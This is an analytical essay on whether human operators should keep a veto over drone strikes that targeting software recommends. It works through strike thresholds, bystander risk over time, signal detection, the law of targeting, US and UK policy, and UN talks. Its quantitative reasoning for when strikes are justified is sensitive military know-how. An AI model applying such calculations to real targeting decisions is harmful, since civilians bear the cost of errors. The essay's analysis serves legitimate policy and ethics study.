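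Urgency can also raise the threshold for striking. *Time-Dependent Utility and Action Under Uncertainty* (Horvitz and Rutledge, 2013) examines emergency treatments that do less good the later they begin. As the benefit of treating a real case shrinks, the threshold for treatment rises. Similarly, a rocket launcher that has already fired half its rockets may be worth half as much as a target, so G falls from 1 to 0.5 and the threshold rises from 90% to about 95%. An operator who thinks "it's now or never" should ask whether the target is about to do harm or is merely becoming less useful to hit.

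Horvitz and Rutledge also built a program, Protos, that works out when further analysis is no longer worth the delay. In a simulated case of possible severe breathing trouble, it stopped after 20 seconds and recommended against the dangerous treatment. When the researchers made delay less harmful, it ran for 40 seconds before reaching the same recommendation. Protos only analysed information it already had, whereas a drone crew can also collect more. The same stopping rule applies to both, which is to continue while the expected improvement in the decision is worth more than the time.

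### How an approval ages

So far the example has ignored bystanders. If the road is clear when the operator approves, and someone has a 0.5% chance each second of walking or driving into the danger area, then

chance that someone has arrived after t seconds = 1 − 0.995ᵗ

The chance that the road is no longer empty is 5% after 10 seconds, 14% after 30 seconds and 26% after a minute. The approval is still on record, but it was based on the road being empty.

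Striking a truck that has passed the 30-second look has a value of +0.76 if nobody else is there. If harming a bystander is scored at −9, the same as a wrongful strike, each percentage point of bystander risk lowers that value by 0.09. Without another check, the value falls to zero after about 17 seconds and to −0.50 after 30 seconds.

The value of a strike also depends on the weapon's flight time. If a missile takes 25 seconds to hit, there is a 12% chance that bystanders will arrive during the flight, and even an immediate launch is worth −0.30. If the crew can divert the missile during the first half of its flight, and notices everyone who arrives in that time, the value rises to about +0.20, though diversion remains a last resort. By this measure, a short flight can protect bystanders more than a late veto. Launching a small drone that dives for seven seconds and can't be called off is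 worth about +0.45, because so little can change before it hits.

The risk to bystanders adds to the risk of a wrong target. The truck in the example has a 98% chance of being a real target and, after 30 seconds, an 86% chance of having no new bystander nearby, so the chance of both is 84%. RAND's *Trying to Forestall the Next Civilian Casualty Horror* (2022) describes an American drone strike in Afghanistan in August 2021 that went wrong in both ways. The military mistook an aid worker for an Islamic State fighter and did not see children outside the frame of the drone's video. The strike killed ten civilians. *Mistakes in War* (2024), which sorts errors in American counterterrorism strikes, has a separate category for civilians who entered the target area after the weapon's release.

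### One bar for "target" and a stricter one for "not a target"

Signal detection theory, which engineers and psychologists use to study how people pick out a signal from noise, assumes that each object gives the observer a stronger or weaker impression of being a target. Real targets give stronger impressions on average, but some harmless trucks look more like targets than some real targets do. Detection sensitivity, written d′, is the distance between the average impression from targets and the average from other objects, measured in standard deviations. An observer with a d′ of 0 can't tell targets from other objects. The software in the example, with its 90% hit rate and 10% false alarm rate, has a d′ of about 2.6.

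The observer also needs a bar, or criterion: how strong the impression must be before striking. A better camera raises d′, while a greater fear of killing civilians raises the bar. Meyer and Kuchar (2020), in *Maximal benefits and possible detrimental effects of binary decision aids*, show that a rational person with a machine's advice should use two bars:

bar after "target" = cost ratio × odds against a target × (false alarm rate ÷ hit rate)

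bar after "not a target" = cost ratio × odds against a target × [(1 − false alarm rate) ÷ (1 − hit rate)]

The cost ratio in the example is 9, and a base rate of 20% means odds of 4 to 1 against a target. An operator without the software would therefore need evidence with a likelihood ratio of 9 × 4 = 36. If the software labels a truck "target", the required ratio falls to 36 × (0.1 ÷ 0.9) = 4, the same figure as before. If it labels the truck "not a target", the required ratio rises to 36 × (0.9 ÷ 0.1) = 324. Striking a truck labelled "not a target" therefore requires evidence 81 times as strong as striking one labelled "target". This factor depends only on the software's accuracy, not on the costs, the base rate or the operator's eyesight.

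Eyesight does affect how often the operator should refuse. With the bar at 4, the best policy for recommended vehicles would be:

| Operator's d′ | Real targets approved | Other vehicles approved |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 19% | 3.0% |
| 2 | 62% | 4.5% |
| 3 | 85% | 2.5% |

When the picture is poor, the operator should refuse to strike about four out of five real targets, because so few look convincing enough. A commander who sees a high veto rate might mistake this correct response to a bad camera for timidity.

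A person and an aid gain more from working together when they are evenly matched. Meyer and Kuchar calculate that if each has a d′ of 1, they can reach at most about 1.3 together. If the aid has a d′ of 2 and the person 1, they can reach at most 2.06, so the person adds almost nothing. These are upper limits because they assume independent information and perfect weighting. In the experiments Meyer and Kuchar review, people changed their threshold in response to the aid's advice, but usually by too little. They gave too little weight to good aids and too much to worthless ones, and either error can make the pair perform worse than its better member alone.

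This supports those who doubt the value of a human check, but only for the task of telling targets from other objects. An operator may also have relevant knowledge that a camera operator's d′ doesn't measure, such as that a market opens at noon.

Douer and Meyer point out that their model ignores time. On that assumption, they find no difference between an operator in the loop and one on the loop, since both have the same information and the final word. The two differ when time is limited. If the operator hasn't finished judging the 69% truck when time runs out, the outcome is worth 0 in the loop and −2.08 on the loop.

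### When to veto

At 69%, the operator in the example needs no special reason to refuse. It is harder to decide what should overturn a strike that already looks justified, such as one on the truck with a 98% chance of being a real target. The odds that this truck is a real target are 40.5 to 1, above the threshold of 9 to 1.

Independent contrary evidence can close that gap. The operator should veto if the evidence is more than 4.5 times as likely to appear when the truck is harmless as when it is a real target. A report from the roadside that the "gun" is a pipe could easily be that strong. The crew's vague unease about the same video probably isn't, though it may be a good reason to look again.

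A changed base rate has the same effect, even if the operator learns nothing new about the truck itself. If the 20% figure described the wrong road, day or hour from the beginning, and the correct figure is 5%, the operator has to redo the calculation. The estimate then drops from 98% to 89.5%, just short of the level needed for a strike. The case is different if the 20% figure was correct but the truck turns off a military supply road onto one where only 5% of vehicles are targets. A known army truck is still an army truck on another road, so whether the operator should lower the estimate and veto depends on why it turned.

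If the picture is out of date, the operator should veto the strike unless someone can check again before the weapon arrives. In the example, the approval stayed valid for about 17 seconds, including the weapon's flight time. That limit would be much longer in an empty desert and shorter beside a bus station.

When nobody has tested the machine in the current conditions, taking a little off its score isn't cautious enough. *Stop Saying "AI"* (2026) warns that AI systems are especially problematic for recommending targets because they tend to fail in unfamiliar conditions. If snow has made the hit and false alarm rates unknown, the operator can give the recommendation a likelihood ratio of 1, which leaves the odds unchanged. The chance of a real target then returns to the base rate of 20%, and the likelihood ratio needed from other evidence rises from 4 to 36. American policy contains a similar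 idea for the weapon itself. According to Firlej and Taeihagh, a weapon that can't complete an engagement as its operators intended should request further input or stop.

If the operator can easily take another look, waiting is justified, and a final refusal is justified only if that look fails or time runs out. The second look must be capable of changing the decision. If the camera can't see through the dust, circling for another minute doesn't help, and the approval becomes more out of date.

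### Objections

The most obvious objection is that the answer depends heavily on a moral judgement. Nobody can measure whether a wrongful strike is nine times as bad as a correct one is good. If it is only twice as bad, the threshold is 67%, and striking the truck at 69% is better than refusing, though looking first is still better. If it is 99 times as bad, the threshold is 99%, and even the 30-second look can't justify a strike. A commander should use a ratio of nine only if willing to say openly that, among strikes made exactly at the threshold, one in ten will be wrongful.

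People's thresholds for acting may not match how bad they say each kind of error would be. In the studies that de Rooij and colleagues review, doctors said they wouldn't treat tuberculosis unless its probability was at least 20% to 50%, while calculations from the harms and benefits put the threshold at about 2% to 3%. One explanation is that the doctors considered it worse to kill a patient with an unnecessary treatment than to let one die of the disease. That may be a mistake or a moral view that the calculations left out. The same dispute arises over drones, because the designers' cut-off also depends on a judgement of how bad each error would be. Douer and Meyer found that an operator who disagrees with that judgement should rely less on the machine, even when the machine is better at recognising targets.

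Some limits should also hold however large the expected benefit. Suppose that the harm of missing a bomb is 80 and the benefit of stopping it is 1. G is then 81, the threshold is 10%, and the calculation permits a strike on a truck that is probably harmless. In *Killing in the Fog of War*, Haque (2012) rejects such pure balancing and argues that, whatever the stakes, a soldier may not intentionally kill someone without reasonably believing that the person is a combatant. On this view, the certainty required above that minimum varies with the harm an error would do, and wrongly killing counts for more than wrongly letting someone die. *Deontological Distinction in War* (2019) replaces reasonable belief with the preponderance of the evidence (more likely than not) and objects to counting the difference between killing and letting die a second time above that minimum. *In Dubious Battle* rejects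 fixed thresholds and defends an approach based on decision theory. An operator who accepts a minimum can apply both tests by vetoing the strike if the chance is below either the calculated threshold or the minimum.

Schmitt and Schauss (2019), in *Uncertainty in the Law of Targeting*, propose a legal formula that weighs the value of an attack's intended effect, multiplied by its probability, against the harm of hitting the wrong target, multiplied by the probability of that harm. They allow more uncertainty for a more valuable target, but warn against applying the formula mechanically and decline to name a precise threshold. They also treat verifying the target as a separate duty. If more than speculative doubt remains, the attacker must use any feasible means of resolving it, even when already certain enough to attack. An operator therefore can't skip an easy check merely because the probability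 is above the 96% at which the arithmetic favours striking, although the time available affects whether a check is feasible. If the truck is carrying only wounded soldiers, it is not a lawful target at any probability.

Nobody can do this in twelve seconds, but much of the work can be done the day before. Planners can estimate the base rate for a road, agree with commanders and lawyers how bad each kind of error would be, and turn these into a short rule, such as "never approve on the recommendation alone; approve with a separate sighting less than fifteen seconds old". Science News' *Decision tree for soldiers could reduce civilian deaths* reports that two psychologists developed a three-question rule for judging vehicles that approach military checkpoints, convoys and patrols, using records of 1,053 encounters with nonhostile vehicles in Afghanistan. Because such records cover only nonhostile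 vehicles, they can be used to estimate how many wrongful shots a rule might prevent, but not how many attackers it would let through. *Training fast and frugal heuristics in military decision making* (Banks, Gamblin and Hutchinson, 2020) describes work with British Army experts on a similarly simple rule for infantry decisions.

A short rule can be no more reliable than the estimates behind it. For example, planners might write a rule for a road where one vehicle in five is a target. If the army's trucks then move elsewhere, an operator who follows the rule will approve strikes on farmers.

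## The case for an operator who can refuse, and what law and policy require

People who consider the veto indispensable think a person who can still stop the strike must be the one to notice when a targeting rule no longer fits, such as when an army's trucks have left a road and only farmers remain. Kirsten Gillibrand, an American senator, expressed this view in a statement to NOTUS: "Lethal decisions require a conscience, not just an algorithm."

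### A wrong decision in Afghanistan

Ramos argues for human judgement by recounting a mistaken decision to fire. In August 2009, Ramos's Ranger platoon had been in a firefight in the Khowst mountains for twenty hours. Intercepted radio calls indicated that the enemy was tracking the patrol and closing in. Snipers with high-powered scopes reported enemy movement, and the machine-gun team confirmed it. Ramos authorised them to fire, but they fired at the wrong place. A gunshot wounded one Ranger, and a ricochet nearly blinded another. Ramos immediately told the commander, "it was my decision and my responsibility."

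This story is an odd defence of human judgement, since a person had the power to refuse and didn't use it. Ramos accepts that AI might have changed the outcome by combining the sensor feeds and pointing out contradictions, but objects to letting it decide as well as inform.

The story partly supports that distinction. Ramos's sources all agreed, but possibly for a shared reason. After the radio intercepts, everyone on the ridge expected the enemy, and two groups of soldiers watching the same movement could easily make the same mistake. A machine that received those reports might have recommended firing too. But the story can't show that a person catches errors a machine would miss. It is more useful as an example of what happened afterwards, when somebody could explain the decision and answer for it.

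### What a person is supposed to add

Ramos mainly argues that people understand scenes that software only matches against patterns. A child crouching by the road could be playing, hiding, hurt or planting a bomb. A figure at an upstairs window could be hanging out washing or preparing to shoot. Soldiers weigh the context and the behaviour of the people around, whereas, in Ramos's words, "AI computes; it does not judge." This argument is about close combat on the ground, and Ramos allows that autonomous weapons may work at high altitude or on the open ocean, where the surroundings are simple. A drone above a country road is a mixed case because it flies in open sky but observes a complex scene on the ground.

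Surrender is an example of what Ramos means. Someone who is clearly surrendering is no longer a lawful target, but people surrender in many ways. They may wave a shirt, climb out of a truck and lie down, or walk towards the drone with their hands out. An operator can often guess what a gesture means without having seen it before, but a detector trained to find armed people may keep giving the same label and score because the person's rifle is still in the picture.

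Ramos goes further, saying that AI "structurally cannot" replace people here and rejecting the view of Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, and others that more data and computing power will overcome its limits. This claim is the weakest part of the argument, because predictions about what AI can never do have often been wrong, and the case for a veto doesn't depend on one. Operators need a way to refuse if the software on today's drones can't interpret the scene. This reason for the veto would lapse if later software could interpret it better than the operator, and supporters would then have to rely on their other reasons.

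One of these is that people hesitate. Suppose the gunman in the back of the truck looks about twelve. The law may still permit the strike, but many soldiers would hold fire, and some would refuse. Software would do either only if its designers had thought of the case. Ruben Gallego, another senator, told NOTUS that once AI takes humans out of the decision, "it becomes easier to kill people", and therefore easier to go to war. Hesitation can also be dangerous, and the crew that faced a car bomb in Iraq had little time for it.

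Another reason is responsibility. A Pentagon official told NOTUS that responsibility for using an AI tool lawfully rests with the operator and the chain of command, "not within the software itself". This alone doesn't require a veto over each strike, because a commander can answer for a weapon that nobody supervises in flight, as commanders already do for artillery. But the International Committee of the Red Cross's *A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons* (2026) warns that users of such weapons probably won't know whom or what they will strike, or when and where. If a commander knew only that a drone would hit something in a valley that afternoon, it is hard to argue that the commander decided to kill a particular driver.

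The last reason concerns the person being targeted, and it would apply even to a machine that never made a mistake. In August 2026 the heads of the UN and the Red Cross warned in a joint statement that the world was close to crossing "a moral red line: the autonomous targeting of humans by machines", according to The Standard's *UN and Red Cross call for urgent rules on autonomous weapons*. A Red Cross expert quoted in Jurist's *Autonomous weapons prompt renewed push for binding global rules* (2026) said that such weapons reduce human life to "data, algorithm, sensor and machine operations".

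The argument applies to more than autonomous weapons. An operator who glances at a grey infrared shape for two seconds and approves the red box around it is also treating the person as data. If the argument is sound, it supports a veto only when the operator considers who is in the picture.

### The law of targeting

Most of the relevant law is in Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. Its rule of distinction allows attacks only on combatants, civilians directly taking part in the fighting, and military objectives. Its rule of proportionality forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians is excessive compared with the concrete military advantage. Under these rules, the crew may attack the truck on the road only if it is a military truck or in military use, and even then they may not destroy it beside a full bus for a small military gain.

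Article 57 also requires people who plan or decide on an attack to do everything feasible to verify the target, and to choose weapons and methods that keep civilian harm as low as feasible. After the decision, the attacker must still cancel or suspend the attack if it "becomes apparent" that the target is not a military one, that it has special protection, or that the civilian harm would be excessive.

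Cancelling an attack corresponds to a veto, and suspending it corresponds to a hold. The crew must cancel if what looked like a gun on a truck turns out to be a pipe, or if the truck is an ambulance, which has special protection. If an army truck stops beside a bus, the truck remains a lawful target, and the crew can suspend the attack until the bus has gone.

The operator's power to refuse is broader than the legal duty to do so. An operator can veto a strike out of doubt or mercy, but might be disciplined for disobeying an order. The law requires refusal only once a legal problem with the strike is apparent, though the duty to verify may require another check before then.

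The United States has not ratified the protocol, but the Red Cross regards the duty to cancel an attack as customary law, which also binds countries outside the treaty. When Britain ratified in 1998, it declared that this duty extends only to people who have the authority and practical ability to cancel or suspend an attack. An analyst who spots a child but has no power over the missile must therefore reach somebody who does. Once the missile is too close to divert, nobody has the practical ability to cancel the attack.

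### Does Article 57 require a person?

The drafters did not have drones with target-recognition software in mind, and the wording supports two readings. One is that a person must be able to intervene at the moment of attack, because something can become apparent only to somebody who understands what it means. Deciding whether harm is excessive also involves weighing lives against military advantage, and that advantage can change within minutes. For example, a truck full of shells matters less once the guns it was supplying have stopped firing. On this reading, an army that removes the last person able to see the target and stop the weapon can no longer comply.

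The other reading is that Article 57 requires a result. The duty to cancel does not specify who must carry it out or how. If the software recognises the bus and breaks off the dive, it has suspended the attack. Planners still have duties, which they can meet by choosing a place and time where buses are unlikely. Supporters of this reading can also point out that armies have long fired shells that nobody can call back, and few people consider them unlawful for that reason.

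The comparison with shells works well for a small drone in a seven-second dive but much less well for a drone that searches for hours. A gunner can know the target shortly before firing, but a planner who launches a hunting drone at noon has not seen the truck it will find at three.

The result reading also has a gap. If nobody is watching, nothing becomes apparent, so an attacker could avoid the duty to cancel by not looking. The duty to take feasible precautions has to close that gap. An army would struggle to justify leaving out a live link and an abort button where they are feasible, but it could say that they were not feasible where the enemy jams every link. The two readings therefore lead to much the same practice for a Reaper with a working satellite link, but they differ over a drone built to complete an attack without one.

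Whether targets have been adequately verified also depends on what counts as one attack. When ten drones struck the field near Bakhmut, humans had chosen only the area. Checking that only soldiers were in the field might have been enough if the whole mission was a single attack, but if each dive was a separate attack, nobody verified any of the targets.

On balance, the result reading better fits the wording of the duty to cancel, while the duties to plan and verify clearly fall on people. Article 57 therefore strongly supports keeping a veto wherever one is practical. It does not plainly require a person to watch every impact, which is one reason supporters of the veto want new law.

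### What American policy requires

The main American policy is Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, which the Pentagon issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023. It requires that commanders and operators be able to apply "appropriate levels of human judgment" when they use force. The directive does not set a minimum time for that judgment, list what an operator has to see, or limit how many recommendations one person may handle. An American government paper from 2018 called "appropriate" a flexible term because the right level can differ between weapons, kinds of fighting and even functions of the same weapon.

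The directive does not require anyone to approve each shot. As the directive uses the term, human judgement includes decisions about how, when, where and why to use a weapon, so a commander can exercise it before launch. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, written before the 2023 revision, explained that the policy allowed new autonomous weapons but required proposals for them to meet high procedural and technical standards. The Pentagon official who spoke to NOTUS said that under the directive a human operator "has always been in the loop". That is hard to reconcile with the directive's own definition of an autonomous weapon, which covers any weapon that can choose and attack targets by itself after someone has switched it on.

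A semi-autonomous weapon, by contrast, engages only individual targets or "specific target groups" that an operator has selected. Human Rights Watch (2023) puts remotely operated armed drones in this category. The boundary is imprecise. An operator who selects the three trucks in a convoy has surely selected a specific group, but if the operator selects "military trucks on this ten-kilometre stretch", the weapon does at least some of the selecting. Just Security describes the wider problem that nobody can agree on what "autonomous weapons" means.

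Senior officials generally have to review a weapon labelled autonomous before development and again before it enters service, although the deputy secretary of defence can waive the review for an urgent military need. A weapon with only a semi-autonomous mode does not need that review. The directive also does not cover systems that are not weapons, so software that only recommends targets on an analyst's screen apparently falls outside it. That is a large gap in a policy that rests on human judgement, because such software can influence that judgement before any weapon is involved.

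Human Rights Watch called the 2023 directive an "inadequate response" to the risks and noted that it did not radically change the 2012 policy. Michael Horowitz, the Pentagon official who presented the revision, also described it as "not a major policy change", according to Breaking Defense (2023).

The directive may soon change more substantially, because on 5 June 2026 President Trump signed a memorandum that gave the Pentagon 90 days to update it. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) describes the aim as faster adoption of AI, with systems that are "robust, steerable, controllable" and clear lines of accountability. A week later, Gallego (2026) wrote to the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, that a hurried revision risked friendly fire and civilian deaths. Gallego asked how the new text would prevent friendly fire caused by AI targeting recommendations as well as by the weapons themselves,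 and raised the possibility that an adversary would trick a hastily fielded system into an accident so that the host country would expel American forces.

The deadline was in early September, but the Pentagon does not appear to have published a new version by early December 2026, so the January 2023 text remains the latest public one. American law requires the secretary to notify the defence committees in Congress within 30 days of any change.

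*U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026) describes a draft defence bill that the Senate Armed Services Committee finished in June. The bill repeats the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" but adds some specific requirements. Systems would have to allow human supervision and include a way to intervene or terminate, with fail-safes for manual control. Controllers would have to receive adequate monitoring data, and systems would have to record how they selected targets. The Pentagon would also have to keep a database of failures and near misses.

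These details would be more useful than the general phrase to an operator with a red box on the screen, because a veto consists mostly of a way to terminate and enough data to know when to use it. A drone that dives without a link to its operator might have trouble meeting such a rule. The draft still sets no minimum time for a decision, and NOTUS points out that it doesn't describe what human judgement would look like. The House committee's version is shorter and leaves more to the Pentagon. When Liang wrote in the summer, it was uncertain whether the Senate's language would pass.

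Horowitz is less worried than Gallego about the rewrite, and told NOTUS that the military would want reliable weapons anyway. But Horowitz thinks Congress could make a difference by writing the central role of human decisions into law. This is becoming more urgent as the Pentagon builds an Autonomous Warfare Command. Vincent (2026) reports in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* that the command should begin operating by October 2027.

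### British plans

Britain's stated policy also does not guarantee the operator a veto over each strike. In 2022 the Ministry of Defence said that weapons which identify, select and attack targets must have "context-appropriate human involvement". This could mean supervision in real time, or limits that people set on the weapon beforehand. However, Britain is a party to the protocol and has to comply with Article 57.

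The government has since promised a "digital targeting web" to connect sensors, commanders and weapons by 2027. In November, Overton (2026), who writes for the research charity Action on Armed Violence, warned in *Autonomous military targeting* that Britain's plans for autonomous targeting raise concerns about human control and civilian casualties. Overton also criticised the ministry for failing to record civilian harm. Without a record of whom the strikes killed, nobody can tell which recommendations the operators should have refused, and a crew that approves everything will look as good as a careful one.

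### The UN talks

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty that restricts particular weapons and has 128 parties. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) often cites the treaty's protocol on blinding lasers as a precedent, because countries banned those weapons before their use became widespread. The parties decide by consensus, so a single country can block a proposal.

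Much of the argument has been about wording. In March 2026, the American delegation opposed the term "human control" and reportedly offered "good faith human judgment and care" instead. Many other delegations found this too weak. Control suggests that somebody can still affect what the weapon does, whereas a commander could exercise judgment and care once, before launch, and have no further involvement. In September the group of experts nevertheless agreed on a set of elements for a future instrument, without deciding its legal form.

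The convention's review conference, which ended on 21 November 2026, did not agree to negotiate a binding treaty. According to Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026), opposition from major military powers, including the United States and Russia, prevented an agreement. The United States preferred voluntary norms, and Russia held that existing law already covers these weapons. The conference instead gave the expert group 2027 and 2028 to draft an instrument. Governments will not decide whether it should be binding until the drafting is finished.

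The Swiss government, whose ambassador presided, called this a "significant step forward". The Red Cross regretted the lack of a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate binding rules. Three days later its president addressed the UN Security Council. The title of Spoljaric's *ICRC president* (2026) includes the demand that no weapon should put the conduct of hostilities "beyond the limits of human control". Campaigners cite the number of supporting states, as in Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. Jurist describes that count a little more cautiously, as including states that are only open to negotiating.

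Even a binding treaty might do little for the operator in the opening scene. Under the experts' working text, a weapon counts as autonomous if it can find, choose and attack a target without an operator stepping in. A drone that waits for approval probably falls outside this definition, so a country could satisfy the treaty by adding an approval button, however little the operator knows when pressing it.

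### When there is no time to refuse

The most serious objection to this approach is that a duty to refuse is meaningless if the operator lacks the time or information to carry it out. An operator with twelve seconds and one blurred picture will rarely discover that a target is unlawful. The duty may even do harm, because it exposes operators to blame for mistakes they had no real chance of catching. Ramos could fairly accept responsibility after twenty hours on that mountain with the authority to hold fire, but an operator approving the eightieth red box of a shift is in a much worse position to do so. People also often follow a machine's wrong advice even when they have the means to catch the error.

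Supporters of the veto reply that armies should limit how fast and where they use these weapons until operators can refuse again. The ICRC would ban autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or that target people directly. For other autonomous weapons, it wants limits on the types of target and on the area, duration, situations and scale of use.

Limiting where a drone may strike can make an approval last much longer. On the road in the earlier example, a bystander had a 0.5% chance of arriving each second, and the approval was valid for about 17 seconds. In open country where that chance is 0.05%, the same approval would last almost three minutes, which is enough time for the operator to look again and call somebody on the ground.

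Limits on pace are simpler. If a proper check takes two minutes, one operator can handle 30 recommendations an hour. Software that makes 120 an hour leaves that operator 30 seconds for each, so the commander must either slow it down or find three more operators. Even a large number of strikes may need only a few operators. American forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first day of the war in Iran, or about 42 an hour. At two minutes each, two operators could have checked them all if the targets had arrived evenly. But extra staff can't help when a single truck will reach a village before an operator can finish the check.

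Limiting the types of target could also reduce the information needed to identify one. ICRC (2026) proposes restricting autonomous weapons to military objectives "by nature", such as tanks, which are military because of what they are. A civilian pickup that fighters have borrowed is a military objective only because of how it is used, which is hard to tell from camera footage. The rule would bar autonomous weapons from attacking the pickup, but they might still attack a tank whose crew is trying to surrender.

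These proposals have weaknesses. The Red Cross designed them for autonomous weapons, and supporters would have to extend them to drones whose operators approve each strike. An enemy that learns of a rule against strikes near houses can park its launchers there. Extra minutes help little if the operator spends them looking at the same misleading video. Planners and commanders set the limits before the drone takes off, so the value of the operator's veto depends largely on their decisions.

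## The case that control must be exercised before the attack

Supporters of the veto want armies to slow down until an operator can use it properly. Others argue that an operator with seconds to decide and no better information than the machine can't be the main safeguard. Michael Santoro, a professor of management, takes this view in the Modern War Institute's *Designing Lethal Decisions* (2026). He argues that people control a weapon mainly by designing it well and deciding beforehand what risks it may take.

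### The white van

Santoro gives the example of a drone that finds a white van after intelligence has linked a threat to such a vehicle but offered little else. The van might be carrying explosives or bread. Defenders of the veto usually argue that an operator can read the context, such as how the van moves, what it is near and whether vans in that district normally behave this way. Santoro answers that if those cues are regular enough to guide a person, engineers can in principle build them into a model. If they aren't, the operator is relying on intuition under stress and fatigue. One person in a hurry will probably also misjudge a situation that is too new for a model trained on extensive operational data.

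Santoro openly makes the argument conditional on the operator having "no more information than the system itself possesses". An operator who has just heard by radio that the village baker drives a white van has information that designers could not have supplied in advance. Information that could "in principle" be built into the system may also take a long time to add, so the drone overhead today may have no data on local driving habits. An operator who is baffled by a strange object can hold fire, whereas a detector may give it a high score. Designers can program the software to stop when a scene is unfamiliar, but this works only if the software can detect that the scene is unfamiliar.

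Santoro is more convincing in arguing that doctrine and rules of engagement should settle in advance how to balance missed threats against wrongful strikes. The earlier calculation depended heavily on the ratio between the harm of a wrongful strike and the benefit of a correct one. If each operator chooses their own ratio, whether the van driver lives may depend on who is on shift. A commander can set one ratio for all operators, with legal advice and without time pressure.

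Kahn (2025), in *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading*, adds that having a person in front of the machine creates "a false sense of security". When a catapult launches an F/A-18 fighter from an aircraft carrier, the pilot keeps both hands off the stick, because the flight computer sets the correct angle and manual corrections make a crash more likely. The pilot remains responsible and watches closely. This example shows that keeping a person off the controls can be safer, but the white van is a much harder case for a computer, because a catapult launch is nearly the same every time and nobody is trying to deceive the flight computer.

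### What people can settle in advance

SIPRI's *Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, which the Stockholm peace research institute wrote with the Red Cross, proposes controls on the weapon and on the surroundings in which an army uses it, along with human supervision. Just Security's *Embedded Human Judgment in the Age of Autonomous Weapons* divides the work among developers, commanders and operators. Developers choose the training data and design the operator's screen. Commanders decide whether to deploy the weapon, and may limit it to one area, certain categories of military objective and a set period. Operators guide the weapon, observe it and stop it if necessary, but in some ways they have the least control of anyone involved.

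Testing matters most to those who would do without the operator's approval. Firlej and Taeihagh call the control that testing provides indirect, because it consists of justified trust in how the weapon performs. They reserve "direct control" for the power to override a decision. *Autonomous control is human control* (2018), a post on the law blog of the International Committee of the Red Cross, defines control as using such a weapon only as far as people can show that it will respect the commander's intent and the law. That may or may not require a person in or on the loop.

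Showing that software rarely misidentifies targets takes a lot of testing. Suppose an army wants to be 95% sure that its software mistakes fewer than one bus in 1,000 for an armoured vehicle. It would have to test the software on about 3,000 buses without finding a single such mistake, because software that errs on one bus in 1,000 would still pass that test about 5% of the time (0.999³⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). The result holds only for conditions like those of the test.

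Limits on area and time can make up for some of what testing can't establish. *Target profiles* (2020), a paper by the British campaign group Article 36, contrasts weapons for which a commander specifies where and when force will fall with weapons that apply force to a type of object. A commander who launches a hunting drone specifies a type of target, such as "military trucks", and the drone's sensors determine where and when it strikes. The smaller the area and the shorter the mission, the more the commander knows about the place and time of the strike.

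Limiting when a drone may attack can greatly reduce the number of civilian vehicles its software wrongly marks as targets. Suppose 20 civilian vehicles an hour use a road by day and the software wrongly marks 10% of them. On an eight-hour daytime patrol, the drone meets 160 and the software marks 16. If the commander allows attacks only in the half-hour before dawn, when two an hour pass, the drone meets one on average, and the expected number of wrong marks falls to 0.1. But army trucks can then use the road unharmed outside that half-hour.

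Santoro would still keep operators at their screens, but to monitor the system as a whole. On the quiet road in the earlier example, the software should mark about 14 vehicles in every 100. If it marks 40 of the next 100 after snow falls, an operator can suspend it without knowing which marks are wrong. This job is more realistic than judging a van in twelve seconds, but it catches only errors that form a pattern. If the software labeled a single wedding party a military convoy, the count would hardly change.

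### Measuring the operator's share

Whether the operator adds anything is partly a question of measurement. Douer and Meyer built their ResQu model to calculate causal responsibility, the share of the outcome that a person's own decisions determine. This is separate from blame and from legal duty. For a weapon whose software labels objects while a person decides, the formula is

Resp(Z) = H(Z|Y) ÷ H(Z)

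Y is the machine's label, "target" or "not a target", and Z is the action taken, strike or no strike. H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty from information theory:

H = −Σ p × log₂ p

Here p is the probability of each possible outcome, and the result is in bits. If the weapon strikes half of all objects, the entropy is 1 bit, as with a coin toss. If it strikes 90% of them, the entropy is 0.47 bits, and if it strikes all of them, the entropy is 0 because there is no uncertainty.

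H(Z) is therefore an outsider's uncertainty about whether the weapon will strike the next object. H(Z|Y), the conditional entropy, is the average uncertainty left once the outsider has seen the machine's label, and it must come from the operator. A responsibility of 0 means that anyone who saw the label could predict the action, so the operator's presence made no difference. A responsibility of 1 means that the label doesn't help predict the action.

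Suppose the machine labels half of all objects "target", and the operator approves 95% of these recommendations and never strikes anything else.

| Step | Calculation | Bits |
|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty after "not a target" | never struck | 0 |
| Uncertainty after "target" | −(0.95 × log₂ 0.95 + 0.05 × log₂ 0.05) | 0.286 |
| Average, H(Z\|Y) | 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 0.286 | 0.143 |
| Without the label, H(Z) | strikes on 47.5% of objects | 0.998 |

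The operator's responsibility is 0.143 ÷ 0.998, or about 14%. An operator who approves 70% of recommendations has about 47%. The figures are lower where the machine recommends few strikes, because the label alone then settles most of the outcomes:

| Recommendations approved | Machine labels 50% "target" | Machine labels 5% "target" |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 0% |
| 99% | 4% | 1% |
| 95% | 14% | 5% |
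| 70% | 47% | 20% |
| 50% | 62% | 30% |

These figures describe what an operator does. To calculate how much an ideal operator should contribute, Douer and Meyer combined the formula with signal detection theory and varied how well the person and the machine tell targets from other objects. The operator's responsibility falls below 20% when the machine's sensitivity (d′) is more than double the operator's, and is close to zero when it is more than triple. It is 40% to 60% when the two are equally good and rises to 60% to 80% when they are equally poor, because a poor machine gives the operator little reason to follow it.

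An operator has more responsibility for the outcome when the operator and the machine disagree about values. If the machine is three times as sensitive as the operator, the operator's responsibility is normally under 10%, but it rises to between 40% and 50% when their thresholds for striking differ more than tenfold. Commanders have good reasons to give the machine and its operators the same priorities, but doing so reduces what the operators contribute.

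The model gives the same value whether the person is in the loop or on the loop. Douer and Meyer conclude that simply demanding a person in the loop can be "misleading and futile". They argue that people contribute significantly only when they have independent information or are better than the machine at choosing what to do.

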